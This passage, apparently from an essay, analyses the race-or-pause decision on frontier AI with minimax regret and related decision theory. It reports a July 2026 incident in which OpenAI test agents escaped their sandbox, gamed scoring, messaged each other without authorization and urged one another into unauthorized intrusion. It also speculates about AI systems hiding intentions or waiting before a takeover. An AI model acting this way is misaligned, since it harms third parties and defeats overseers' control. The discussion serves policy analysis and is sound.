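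The same thing happens with racing and pausing. Over the original six columns, racing averages about 48 and pausing 65, so the Laplace rule recommends a pause. Splitting one column into three according to the Norwegian winter raises racing's average to 58.75 and lowers pausing's to 53.75, so the rule recommends racing. The economist Ken Binmore considers this sensitivity fatal to the Laplace rule. As Gustafsson reports the argument, a person who knows nothing about the states has no grounds for treating two copies of one state as two equally probable states.

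### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because any plausible rule for decisions without probabilities is sensitive to how people divide up the states. His argument is a proof that no rule can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- *Expansion consistency*: adding another option does not change how two existing options rank against each other.
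- *Pairwise state symmetry*: if only two options are available, and one becomes the other when two states swap outcomes, the options are equally good, provided neither state is more probable than the other in the decision maker's opinion.
- *State-individuation invariance*: splitting a state into two duplicates does not change how the options rank. This is Milnor's column duplication under another name.
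- *Strong statewise dominance*: an option that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in at least one, is the better option.
- *Transitivity*: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

The proof uses three options. At first there are only A and B and only two states. A is worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while B is worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Splitting state 2 into duplicates 2a and 2b, and later adding C, gives this table:

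| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. In the two-state table, swapping the states turns A into B. By symmetry, A and B are equally good.
2. Splitting state 2 into 2a and 2b only makes a copy. By state-individuation invariance, A and B are still equally good.
3. Adding C does not change how A and B compare. By expansion consistency, they are equally good in the full table.
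4. If only B and C are available, swapping states 1 and 2b turns B into C. By symmetry, B and C are equally good.
5. Adding A does not change how B and C compare. By expansion consistency, they are equally good in the full table.
6. By transitivity, A and C are equally good in the full table.

But C is worth as much as A in states 1 and 2b, and more in state 2a, so strong dominance requires C to be better. The conditions therefore contradict one another.

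Under the Laplace rule, the chain fails at step 2, because the split raises B's average above A's. Under minimax regret, step 2 holds but the last step fails. The best available utility is 2 in every state, and each of the three options falls short of it by 1 in at least one state, so all three have a maximum regret of 1. Minimax regret therefore ranks C equal to an option that C dominates.

According to Gustafsson, minimax regret violates both expansion consistency and strong dominance. A defender could reject expansion consistency because an act's regret depends by definition on what else is available, but that alone would not save dominance. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of expansion consistency, which Puppe and Schlag use in their axioms for the rule: adding an act that is never the only best act in any state does not change the ranking of the others. Every option that Gustafsson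 adds is of this kind. For instance, C ties with A in state 1 and with B in state 2a, and is worse than B in state 2b. The proof therefore needs only the weaker condition, and the rule has to violate dominance in this example.

Two repairs are possible, but each violates another condition. The decision maker could remove dominated options before calculating regrets. A and B are tied until C is added, but A is then removed, which violates expansion consistency. The decision maker could instead apply minimax regret to two options at a time. A then ties with B, and B ties with C, but C beats A, which violates transitivity.

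None of this affects a choice between racing and pausing alone. With only two acts, a dominant act always wins, and expansion consistency matters only once there is a third act, which can then change the verdict. In the four-column table, which leaves out warning shots, racing wins with a maximum regret of 60 against 70 for pausing. Suppose the developer could also offer to merge with its rivals into a single project, worth 95 if alignment is hard and rivals build, and 10 in the other three columns. The offer has a maximum regret of 90, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But adding it raises racing's regret to 75 in the column where the merger does well, while pausing's maximum regret stays at 70, so the verdict changes from racing to pausing.

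Milnor's results explain why minimax regret's rankings must depend on the menu. Maskin reports that Milnor proved only the Laplace rule has all four of these properties: its rankings do not depend on the menu, it never selects an option that is worse than another in every state, relabelling the states does not affect it, and neither does adding the same amount to a whole column. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call the last property "bonus invariance", and Savage was asking for it when he complained that a tax nobody can avoid should not influence a choice. Minimax regret has the last three properties and is not the Laplace rule, so it cannot have the first.

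The proof is most open to challenge where it applies symmetry for the second time. Step 1 treats state 1 as interchangeable with the whole of state 2, and step 4 treats it as interchangeable with half of state 2. A person with any rough sense of the odds would find it hard to accept both. Gustafsson answers a related worry, that symmetry assumes equal probabilities from the start, by noting that maximin and minimax regret also satisfy symmetry without assigning equal probabilities in general. That answer is fair for someone who is completely ignorant, but it also means the theorem has less force for a decision maker with vague opinions about alignment and rivals, as most participants in the dispute over AI have.

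### Worlds that no option distinguishes

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reached a similar result by another route in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. The post simplifies a theorem by the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow, and treats worlds as sets of possibilities that a decision maker can describe in more or less detail. Under the relevant axiom, *coarse-graining invariance*, merging two worlds should not change the ranking of two options if each option has the same utility in both worlds.

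Three other axioms are often combined with this one. The first requires preferences to be transitive. The second, dominance, says that an option does not rank below another if it is at least as good in every world, and ranks above it if it is better in every world. The third says that only the utilities matter, not which worlds they occur in. Any ranking that satisfies all four axioms must treat options as equal if they have the same best and worst utilities. Hurwicz's own rule does this by taking a weighted average of the two. Pettigrew observes that the axioms "sail very close to inconsistency", because strengthening the dominance axiom as Gustafsson does produces a contradiction.

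This theorem does not apply to minimax regret, which compares utilities within each world and so depends on where they occur. For example, if one option is worth 0, 1 and 2 in three worlds and another is worth 1, 2 and 0, the two have the same utilities, but the first has a maximum regret of 1 and the second has a maximum regret of 2.

Coarse-graining invariance is a reasonable demand, and minimax regret meets it for a choice between two acts. But meeting it does not prevent the reversals between racing and pausing, because those cases merge worlds in which at least one act differs in value. For instance, when alignment is hard and rivals abstain, a warning shot changes the value of racing, so the condition does not apply. A split between benign and hostile rivals is even further from meeting the condition, since it changes the value of both acts.

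Some merges do not change the minimax regret verdict even though the condition does not cover them. If alignment is hard and rivals build, a warning shot raises the utility of both acts by the same amount, so the regrets stay the same and merging the columns with and without a warning shot does not affect the verdict. A merge can change the verdict only if the acts' regrets differ between the two states, and an analyst must fill in both columns to check this.

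### Separating states by their outcomes

The arbitrariness would disappear if there were a correct way to divide the states. Gustafsson considers the proposal that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and that two states count as distinct exactly when some possible option has different outcomes in them.

He says "possible" instead of "available" because, if only the available options mattered, adding an option could split a state, and a rule sensitive to the split could then rank the old options differently. That would violate expansion consistency. A person who uses minimax regret has already given up expansion consistency, so they could adopt the narrower "available" version without giving up any further principle.

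Gustafsson also worries that his proposal would probably "explode the number of states", because for almost any way of dividing a state, some conceivable act has different outcomes in the two parts. For example, a mild Norwegian winter and a harsh one would count as different states because the weather affects the outcome of a bet on it, even though it doesn't affect the outcome of racing or pausing. The Laplace rule would then have to assign equal probabilities to a vast number of states, most of them irrelevant to the choice.

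The irrelevant columns don't affect the minimax regret comparison, since they are duplicates as far as racing and pausing are concerned, and restricting the test to available acts would remove them anyway. But both versions of the proposal also require the analyst to include the relevant columns, which separate benign rivals from hostile ones, and cases where a slower field avoids catastrophe from cases where it does not. The proposal does identify a partition that is not arbitrary, but racing and pausing tie on it, so minimax regret gives no verdict.

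### Small worlds

Savage had a more modest view of what a table of states could be. He compared two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its logical extreme, the first requires a person to consider every policy for the rest of their life, in full detail and against every possible state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. People have to confine their attention artificially to a *small world*, a decision problem simple enough that they can look before they leap.

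Savage wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds." He suspected that the choice depended on judgment and experience and that no complete set of principles was possible. He was reassured that everyone has a great deal of practice at it and that people agree fairly well about the results. That is true for everyday decisions such as making an omelet, but much less so for frontier AI, where analysts have no earlier cases to practice on and disagree about which distinctions matter.

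Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains the restriction to small worlds by how Savage expected people to form their opinions. They start with snap judgments, work out what they would believe and choose under various hypotheses, and revise the judgments until they no longer conflict. Savage did this himself when Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to two gambling problems were inconsistent. The procedure works only if a person can examine all the relevant hypotheses in advance, which nobody can do in a large world such as scientific research.

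This kind of revision would not help an analyst who finds that the four-column table favors racing and the six-column table favors pausing. The utilities in the four-column table are exact averages of those in the six-column table, so the judgments behind the two tables already agree, and the conflict comes from applying minimax regret to both.

### Verdicts that should survive refinement

Critics have asked why anyone should rely on a small-world verdict if a more detailed description would overturn it. Expected utility theory, if formulated properly, avoids this problem because it ranks the acts the same way at every level of detail. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call such a theory *partition invariant* and cite the philosopher James Joyce for the point. A person using such a theory can therefore rely on the answer to the small problem.

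Thoma and Weisberg examine a theory without this property, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one of their examples, a gamble with an equal chance of yielding 0, 1 or 2 has a risk-weighted value of 5/9. Grouping the two lower outcomes and giving the group its own risk-weighted value of 1/4 lowers the gamble's value to 4/9.

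The effect can reverse a choice. Buchak's theory is supposed to explain why many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the sure million scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901. But how well a person's life goes after winning any of these prizes is still uncertain. When Thoma and Weisberg include that uncertainty, the sure million scores about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the theory recommends the gamble to the cautious people whose preference it was meant to justify.

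They give two reasons for preferring the finest description when the level of detail affects the result. First, a small world is a model of the full problem, and the things a person values are found in the detailed outcomes. Second, a detail that could change the decision is relevant and belongs in the description. They are arguing against Buchak's theory, but both reasons apply to minimax regret, which is also sensitive to the partition. The reasons count equally against the four-column table, which omits warning shots, and the six-column table, which merges benign rivals with hostile ones.

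A possible reply, which Thoma and Weisberg take from the philosopher Edward McClennen, is that the agent decides how far to look into the outcomes of a choice. Anything beyond that point has no bearing on the evaluation. Thoma and Weisberg object that this makes recommendations depend heavily on framing. The interest earned on $1 million may seem irrelevant to someone choosing between gambles, but the same person will care about it in another context. The same objection applies to a developer that ignores its rivals' character in a regret table and then spends heavily on finding out what they are like.

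In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats a small world as something people construct in order to judge probability and utility, so no small world has to be the correct one. An expected utility analysis is then only an argument that compares the actual problem to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. If regret tables have the same status, the four-column and six-column tables are competing arguments about racing and pausing. Someone who defends one of them has to explain why its columns suit the problem, and cannot appeal to the minimax regret rule for support.

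### States as fine as the decision needs

A more practical reply is that a table should be only as detailed as the decision requires. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* sets a similar standard for a man who fears that death has an appointment with him in either Damascus or Aleppo. The states he uses should be outside his causal influence and "sufficiently specific given his interests". If he only wants to avoid the appointment, two states are enough. The standard is harder to apply to racing and pausing because the decision maker's interests extend to almost everything that might follow.

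If an analyst stops splitting states when the verdict stops changing, the stopping point under minimax regret depends on which column they split next. Under expected utility, the verdict stops changing at once. Adding warning shots to the four-column table only where alignment is hard and rivals build leaves the verdict at race, which makes the table seem detailed enough, but adding them where alignment is hard and rivals abstain changes the verdict to pause. To be sure that no further split matters, the analyst would have to try them all, which is the task that small worlds were meant to avoid.

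David Lewis's test for a partition concerns utilities rather than verdicts. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that a partition is *rich* if adding a full hypothesis about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts would not change the value of any act in any state. Joyce thought this too demanding. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), he argued that Lewis's theory does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life.

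The six-column table is not rich, because learning that a rival is hostile lowers the value of pausing from 20 to 0. However, a table can be rich without splitting its states down to single outcomes. Lewis denied that the outcome an act would have is always settled, but accepted that the chances of the outcomes are settled, so a rich state can leave a matter of objective chance unresolved.

That distinction matters for the value of 30 given to pausing when alignment is hard, rivals build and no warning comes. Suppose the table already separates benign from hostile rivals, and the only remaining question is whether a slower field would avoid catastrophe. If there is an objective 30 percent chance that it would, the column need not be split. Racing's maximum regret is then 90 and pausing's is 100, so minimax regret favors racing. If a slower field is already bound to succeed or bound to fail,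 and the 30 percent only measures ignorance about which, the column has to be split. Racing's maximum regret then rises to 100 and the two acts tie. An analyst would need to know which case holds to apply Lewis's test, and current knowledge of how hard alignment is does not settle that.

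## Alignment difficulty, rivals and warning shots as columns

The six columns of the running example differ in whether alignment is easy or hard, whether rivals build or abstain, and whether a warning shot comes. No general rule determines which distinctions to use, so an analyst has to defend these with evidence about AI. Pausing has its largest regret (70) when alignment is easy and rivals build. Racing has its largest regret (90) when alignment is hard, rivals abstain and no warning shot comes.

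### Easy or hard alignment

Racing is the better act in every column where alignment is easy, and pausing in every column where it is hard, so a table that doesn't separate the two cases understates the worst regret of both acts. Advocates of slowing down insist that the table include the hard columns. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safety research takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity dies or loses power unless developers slow down enough to do it. He says that people who accept these scenarios as realistic but reject restraint are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" in them.

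Opponents of a long pause insist on including columns where alignment is easy. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, notes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality. The author expected ordinary commercial incentives to make most advanced AI systems more ethical than most people, and thought the behavior of real systems gave little support to the arguments for catastrophe.

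In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to the agents gaming the scoring of tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting goals from other agents. The agents left each other messages in a shared software store, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, attempts to find hidden files or probe the testing system became more common, and training reinforced them.

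The incident does not show which column describes the actual world. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that it was clear evidence that society does not know how to build more powerful agents fully safely. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, replies that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. Each side can cite one agent's recorded reasoning. The agent concluded that it should not do unauthorized harm to Hugging Face and paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. If better isolation and monitoring would prevent a repeat, the incident is compatible with easy alignment. If training keeps producing such behavior in forms that are harder to detect, the incident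 is an early sign of hard alignment.

The boundary between easy and hard is also vague. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, replaces the two categories with a continuous unknown, the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a month of work provides. Gan's hypothetical regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and also limit how far development falls behind schedule. In the numerical scenario, safety research has to cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57. At Gan's baseline productivity, that would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30. The regulator can therefore meet both limits only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the baseline.

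If "easy" means that the cap is achievable, the boundary between easy and hard depends on the permitted delay. The analyst therefore has to decide how long a pause can last before drawing that boundary. Under the same formula, a 6-month delay would require 72 percent of baseline productivity and a 24-month delay only 41 percent. If true productivity were 60 percent of the baseline, alignment would be too hard for a 6-month delay but might not be for a 12-month one. Gan's baseline comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units.

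### Rivals who build or abstain

Each act's worst column also depends on what rivals do. If the decision maker were certain that rivals would build, three columns of the running example would remain. Maximum regret would be 30 for racing and 70 for pausing, so the verdict would be to race. If the decision maker were certain that rivals would abstain, maximum regret would be 90 for racing and 10 for pausing, so the verdict would be to pause.

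Critics of a pause therefore stress that rivals could keep building. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which warned that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

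Those estimates show why "build" is an imprecise category. A rival that needs a year to catch up could build throughout a six-month pause without taking the lead. Rivals can also slow down without stopping. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would reserve at least 70 percent of a developer's computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. A rival under that rule could still use 5 percent to make its models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed in Gan's scenario, so an analyst could reasonably put it in either column.

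Advocates of an agreement between countries stress the case in which rivals also hold back. Carlsmith argues that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. It may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In his two-country example, a country estimates the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds ASI first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world order also falls somewhere between the two countries' preferences.

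We can turn his example into a regret table. Let extinction be worth 0, a world order led by the decision maker 1, and one led by the competitor *v*. Suppose the shared order is worth the average of 1 and *v*, and the decision maker builds first if it rushes.

| | Competitor rushes | Competitor holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hold back | 0.4*v* | 0.45(1 + *v*) |

If *v* is one half, the maximum regret is 0.175 for rushing and 0.3 for holding back, so minimax regret recommends rushing. It recommends holding back when *v* exceeds about 0.65. A decision maker who could tolerate living under its competitor's order therefore has reason to hold back even without knowing what the competitor will do. But Carlsmith notes that some actors may not believe in the danger at all and will rush regardless. Against such an actor, the second column no longer applies, and rushing is better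 for every *v* from 0 to 1.

### An argument from secret defection

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses minimax regret to argue against pausing. It describes a capability threshold beyond which one actor's advantage sustains itself and the others give up competing. The author argues that a country could cross this threshold in secret, because a program heading for it may look just like ordinary AI development or safety research until the last moment. The author uses minimax regret because nobody could then reliably estimate the probability that a rival would secretly break an agreement or that the attempt would succeed.

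The only states in the argument are whether a side secretly defects and whether its defection succeeds. Pausing leads to maximum regret when a rival defects successfully and permanently subordinates the side that paused. Defecting leads to maximum regret when the defector is caught and suffers sanctions or a military strike. The author assumes that the gain from winning far exceeds the loss from this penalty, and concludes that defecting minimizes maximum regret.

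The post gives no figures, but its argument is easier to check with illustrative values of 100 for winning, 50 for the status quo, 30 for being caught and 0 for subordination. The first three columns below contain that argument.

| | Rival defects, defecting first would win | Rival abstains, defection succeeds | Rival abstains, defector is caught | Rival abstains, builder loses control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
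| Utility of defecting | 100 | 100 | 30 | −X |
| Utility of pausing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Regret of defecting | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50 + X |
| Regret of pausing | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Over those three columns, the maximum regret is 100 for pausing and 20 for defecting, so defecting is the minimax regret choice. Pausing is still better when a defector would be caught, so the post's description of it as "robustly dominated" is too strong under the usual definition of dominance.

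A commenter objected that the AI systems might win, leaving every country extinct or permanently powerless. A defector would then lose along with everyone else. The commenter added that this risk may fall over time as people learn to manage it, and that a pause would give them time to learn.

In the fourth column, which represents the objection, the builder loses control, at a utility of −X, while pausing preserves the status quo. Defecting then has a maximum regret of 50 + X, so the verdict changes to pausing when X exceeds 50, which means that losing control is worse than subordination by more than half the difference between subordination and winning. Most people who take extinction seriously would accept that it is, but someone who regards subordination as nearly as bad as extinction would not.

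The new column also assumes that the rival abstains. In another state, the rival defects and loses control, whereas the decision maker would have succeeded safely. Pausing is then worth −X and defecting is worth 100, so pausing has a regret of 100 + X. This exceeds defecting's maximum regret of 50 + X, so minimax regret again favors defecting, however bad the loss of control is. A developer confident that it is more careful than its rivals would want this column in the table.

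The author replied that pausing is dominated even for someone who takes extinction risk very seriously. The model does assume that winning has positive value, and the author conceded that winning becomes a lottery instead of a clear reward if the winner might face catastrophe. But the author thought alignment risk makes a pause harder to maintain, since outsiders can't tell whether a rival is using its computers for alignment research or for defection. The commenter had suggested verifying a pause by limiting chip factories and large data centers. The author answered that the threshold concerns capability, which new methods might raise without more computing power. The author also expected that evidence gathered during a pause would be consistent with alignment either improving or not improving, and that the actors most likely to defect would be the most reckless.

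This reply is mostly about whether a pause would work, and it doesn't address the regret calculation for the added column. Its mention of a lottery is relevant, though, because treating the race as a lottery averages the loss of control into the value of winning. Suppose X is 100 and the chance of losing control is 15 percent. Winning is then worth 85 − 15 = 70. That is still more than the status quo, so the maximum regret of defecting remains 20, while pausing has a regret of at least 70. If loss of control has its own column, the maximum regret is 150 for defecting and 100 for pausing. Someone who accepts the 15 percent estimate would therefore defect if they average the risk in, but pause if they give it a separate column.

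### A 15 percent risk inside the act of racing

Roussel and colleagues also treat catastrophe as an average, but they reach a conclusion more favorable to pausing. Their May 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, models two countries that each choose to race toward ASI or pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winning country raced and zero if it paused. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. It is much lower than the 75 percent that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project for about 18 months of full-speed development.

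The model gives a safe win a value of 1 and a safe loss a value of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe has the value −*C* for both countries, whichever of them caused it. If *s* is one country's probability of avoiding catastrophe when it wins, and *r* is its rival's, the country's expected utility is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

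Racing raises the chance of winning against a rival that pauses, by an amount that depends on technological uncertainty, *σ*. When *σ* is small, a slight lead in capability almost guarantees victory, so racing is more tempting.

The paper derives the values of *C* at which a country switches from racing to pausing. For two equally capable countries, its formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* is at least | Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* is at least |
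|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Both pause if *C* is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). Between those values, each country pauses only if it expects the other to pause (Trust). When one country is ahead, a fourth situation can arise, in which the leader pauses and the weaker country races to overtake it (Subversion). Roussel and colleagues' main finding is that a moratorium can serve each country's own interest if a catastrophe is bad enough. The second and third rows show that more uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage each make pausing rational at a lower *C*.

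Their analysis does not use minimax regret. A much simpler table, which is not one of their results, shows how much depends on averaging the 15 percent. In this table, a safe win from racing is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −*C*, and pausing is worth 0.5 in either case. The 0.5 matches their formula for a winner-takes-all contest in which two equally capable countries both pause.

| | Racing would be safe | Racing would be catastrophic | Average at 15 percent risk |
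|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of racing | 1 | −*C* | 0.85 − 0.15*C* |
| Utility of pausing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regret of racing | 0 | 0.5 + *C* | |
| Regret of pausing | 0.5 | 0 | |

In the averaged column, racing is better if 0.85 − 0.15*C* exceeds 0.5, that is, if *C* is below about 2.3. If catastrophe has its own column, the maximum regret is 0.5 + *C* for racing and 0.5 for pausing. Pausing then minimizes maximum regret for every positive *C*, even if a catastrophe is only a tenth as bad as a safe win is good.

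With the separate column, the verdict would be the same if the 15 percent were 75 percent or one in a million. That discards the survey evidence, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys face significant model uncertainty. The simplified table also leaves out the possibility that a racing rival causes the catastrophe. Adding a column in which the rival would cause a catastrophe and the decision maker would have won safely makes racing the verdict for every positive *C*, as in the argument about secret defection.

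### Whether a warning has already come

Splitting the states where alignment is hard into those with a warning and those without shows the worst regret of racing, because a racing developer discovers the danger in time only if there is a warning.

Supporters of an immediate halt insist on including a column for worlds with no warning shot. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post that cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call for such a halt, finds it "quite plausible" that no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and says that policymakers should not wait for one. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* gives reasons to doubt that a failed takeover will provide the warning. Few AI systems would be capable enough to do frightening damage yet too weak to succeed, and a system in that range would probably recognize that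 it was too weak and wait. The piece gives only about a 5 percent chance that a system would attempt a takeover it expected to fail.

OpenAI considers the July 2026 incident a warning shot "for us and for the world", which might lead an analyst to rule out the columns without a warning. Whether the incident counts as one depends on the definition. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that this definition requires large-scale harm, so a break-in at one company does not qualify. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* also describes a broader usage, which includes any event caused by AI that inspires concern, even if people stop the system before it does harm. The July incident clearly meets that definition.

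*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 also require actual harm before most incidents have to be reported. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report every case of smallpox.

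Reactions to the incident have been as divided as the definitions. Nate Soares, co-author of a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, said in KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026) that it should be a warning not to make models smarter. In the same report, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that the abilities used in such attacks are also useful for defense, and that the disclosure suited a company that needs to raise money. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats the incident as a warning to those who defend hospitals, utilities and banks. A government that reads it this way might spend more on cyber defense without restricting frontier development.

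The reading an analyst adopts changes which columns of the running example remain. The table below keeps the original utilities.

| Reading of the July incident | Remaining columns | Maximum regret of racing | Maximum regret of pausing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a warning shot | All six | 90 | 70 | Pause |
| A warning shot that could also happen if alignment is easy | The two easy columns and the two hard columns with a warning | 30 | 70 | Race |
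| A warning shot that shows alignment is hard | The two hard columns with a warning | 30 | 0 | Pause |

In the middle row, an alarming event surprisingly changes the verdict from pausing to racing. The verdict changes because the hard columns with a warning give racing a utility of 60 or 40, on the assumption that the incident exposes the danger in time. If developers carry on until catastrophe anyway, racing is worth 0, as it is without a warning. An analyst who deletes the columns without a warning merely because an incident has occurred is therefore assuming that the warning will lead people to avert the catastrophe.

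A warning shot may not slow the race. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions that a warning has to meet, including that it comes early enough, makes a strong impression, surprises people, is blamed on AI and turns people against further development. The paper warns that backlash after a cyberattack could turn into demand for AI-based defense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of the race. In that model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower alike, so increasing the harm does not change the advantage of being first. A warning shot alone therefore leaves the race much as it was, and may speed it up if developers rate their own chances above their rivals'.

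Earlier incidents support the doubt. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The main response in Washington was one congressional hearing, which also covered other subjects. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies, which drew even less reaction. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several of the warning signs it had seen.

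The July incident drew a stronger response. The leaders of a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records. Anthropic checked its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, delayed its training runs for frontier models and said it would pace capabilities when safety required it. These steps show that a warning can slow a developer for a time. They fall well short of the lasting halt that some advocates consider necessary, and it is unclear how long a delay must last for the warning to count as effective.

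Defining a warning shot by the response to it avoids the argument about how much harm is enough, but the definition is circular. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* complains that the term has a "viciously circular definition", because people promise to be convinced by whatever event convinces them. An analyst who adopts this definition can identify a warning shot only after the response, too late to use it in choosing between racing and pausing. Until then, the columns without an effective warning should stay in the table, and the verdict in the running example is still to pause.

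### Ways a pause can go wrong

The running example assumes that if alignment is easy and rivals abstain, a pause only delays the benefits of AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes states in which a pause does much more damage. The author estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. This could happen if governments kept extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors under a three-month moratorium, and the shutdown later became part of a plan to close every plant. If developers had to prove a system safe before resuming, the author doubted they could do it even in decades, because an AI system might hide its intentions.

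Suppose an analyst adds a column in which alignment is easy, rivals abstain and the pause never ends. Racing is worth 100, and pausing is worth some lower number *u*. The regret of pausing is 100 − *u*, which exceeds racing's 90 only if *u* is below 10. So the new column changes the verdict to racing only for someone who thinks a world without advanced AI is less than a tenth of the way from catastrophe to the best outcome. A person who cares mainly about ordinary human life continuing would reject such a low value. The essay gives some support for a low value, since its author expects AI to make people perhaps several orders of magnitude richer and to speed up cures for aging and disease.

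Enforcement could also lower *u*. The author argues that a long ban would become harder to maintain as computing power became cheaper and training methods improved. Even if an international ban raised the cost of making computer hardware by 1,000 percent, a decade of progress might cancel the increase. Governments would also have to stop small experiments and the exchange of ideas that make training more efficient. The author tentatively concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

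The verdict in this table depends on the exact value assigned to living under such a state. At 15 points, pausing has a maximum regret of 85 and remains the verdict, but at 5 points its maximum regret is 95 and the verdict changes to racing. According to the essay, a police state is better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe is clearly imminent, which would put its value above 0. It is hard to see what evidence could reliably place it above or below 10.

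The verdict also depends on whether this outcome has its own column. If a pause had a 50 percent chance of becoming a police state worth 5, and was otherwise worth 90, its average value would be 47.5 and its regret 52.5. That is less than the 70 it already has when alignment is easy and rivals build, so the verdict would still be to pause. With a separate column, the verdict is to race, whether the chance is 50 percent or far below 1 percent.

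Carlsmith supports considerable effort to make restraint possible, but he too says it could do harm. It could give authoritarian governments an advantage. In the running example, a developer that pauses while rivals build gets 20 if alignment is easy. If an authoritarian rival would reduce that to 0, pausing has a regret of 90 and the two acts tie. Restraint could also create an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power that lets capabilities jump when a pause ends. If alignment is hard and the jump leads to catastrophe, pausing might be worth 0 where racing would have been worth 60 because a warning came in time. Pausing then has a regret of 60, which is too small to change the verdict.

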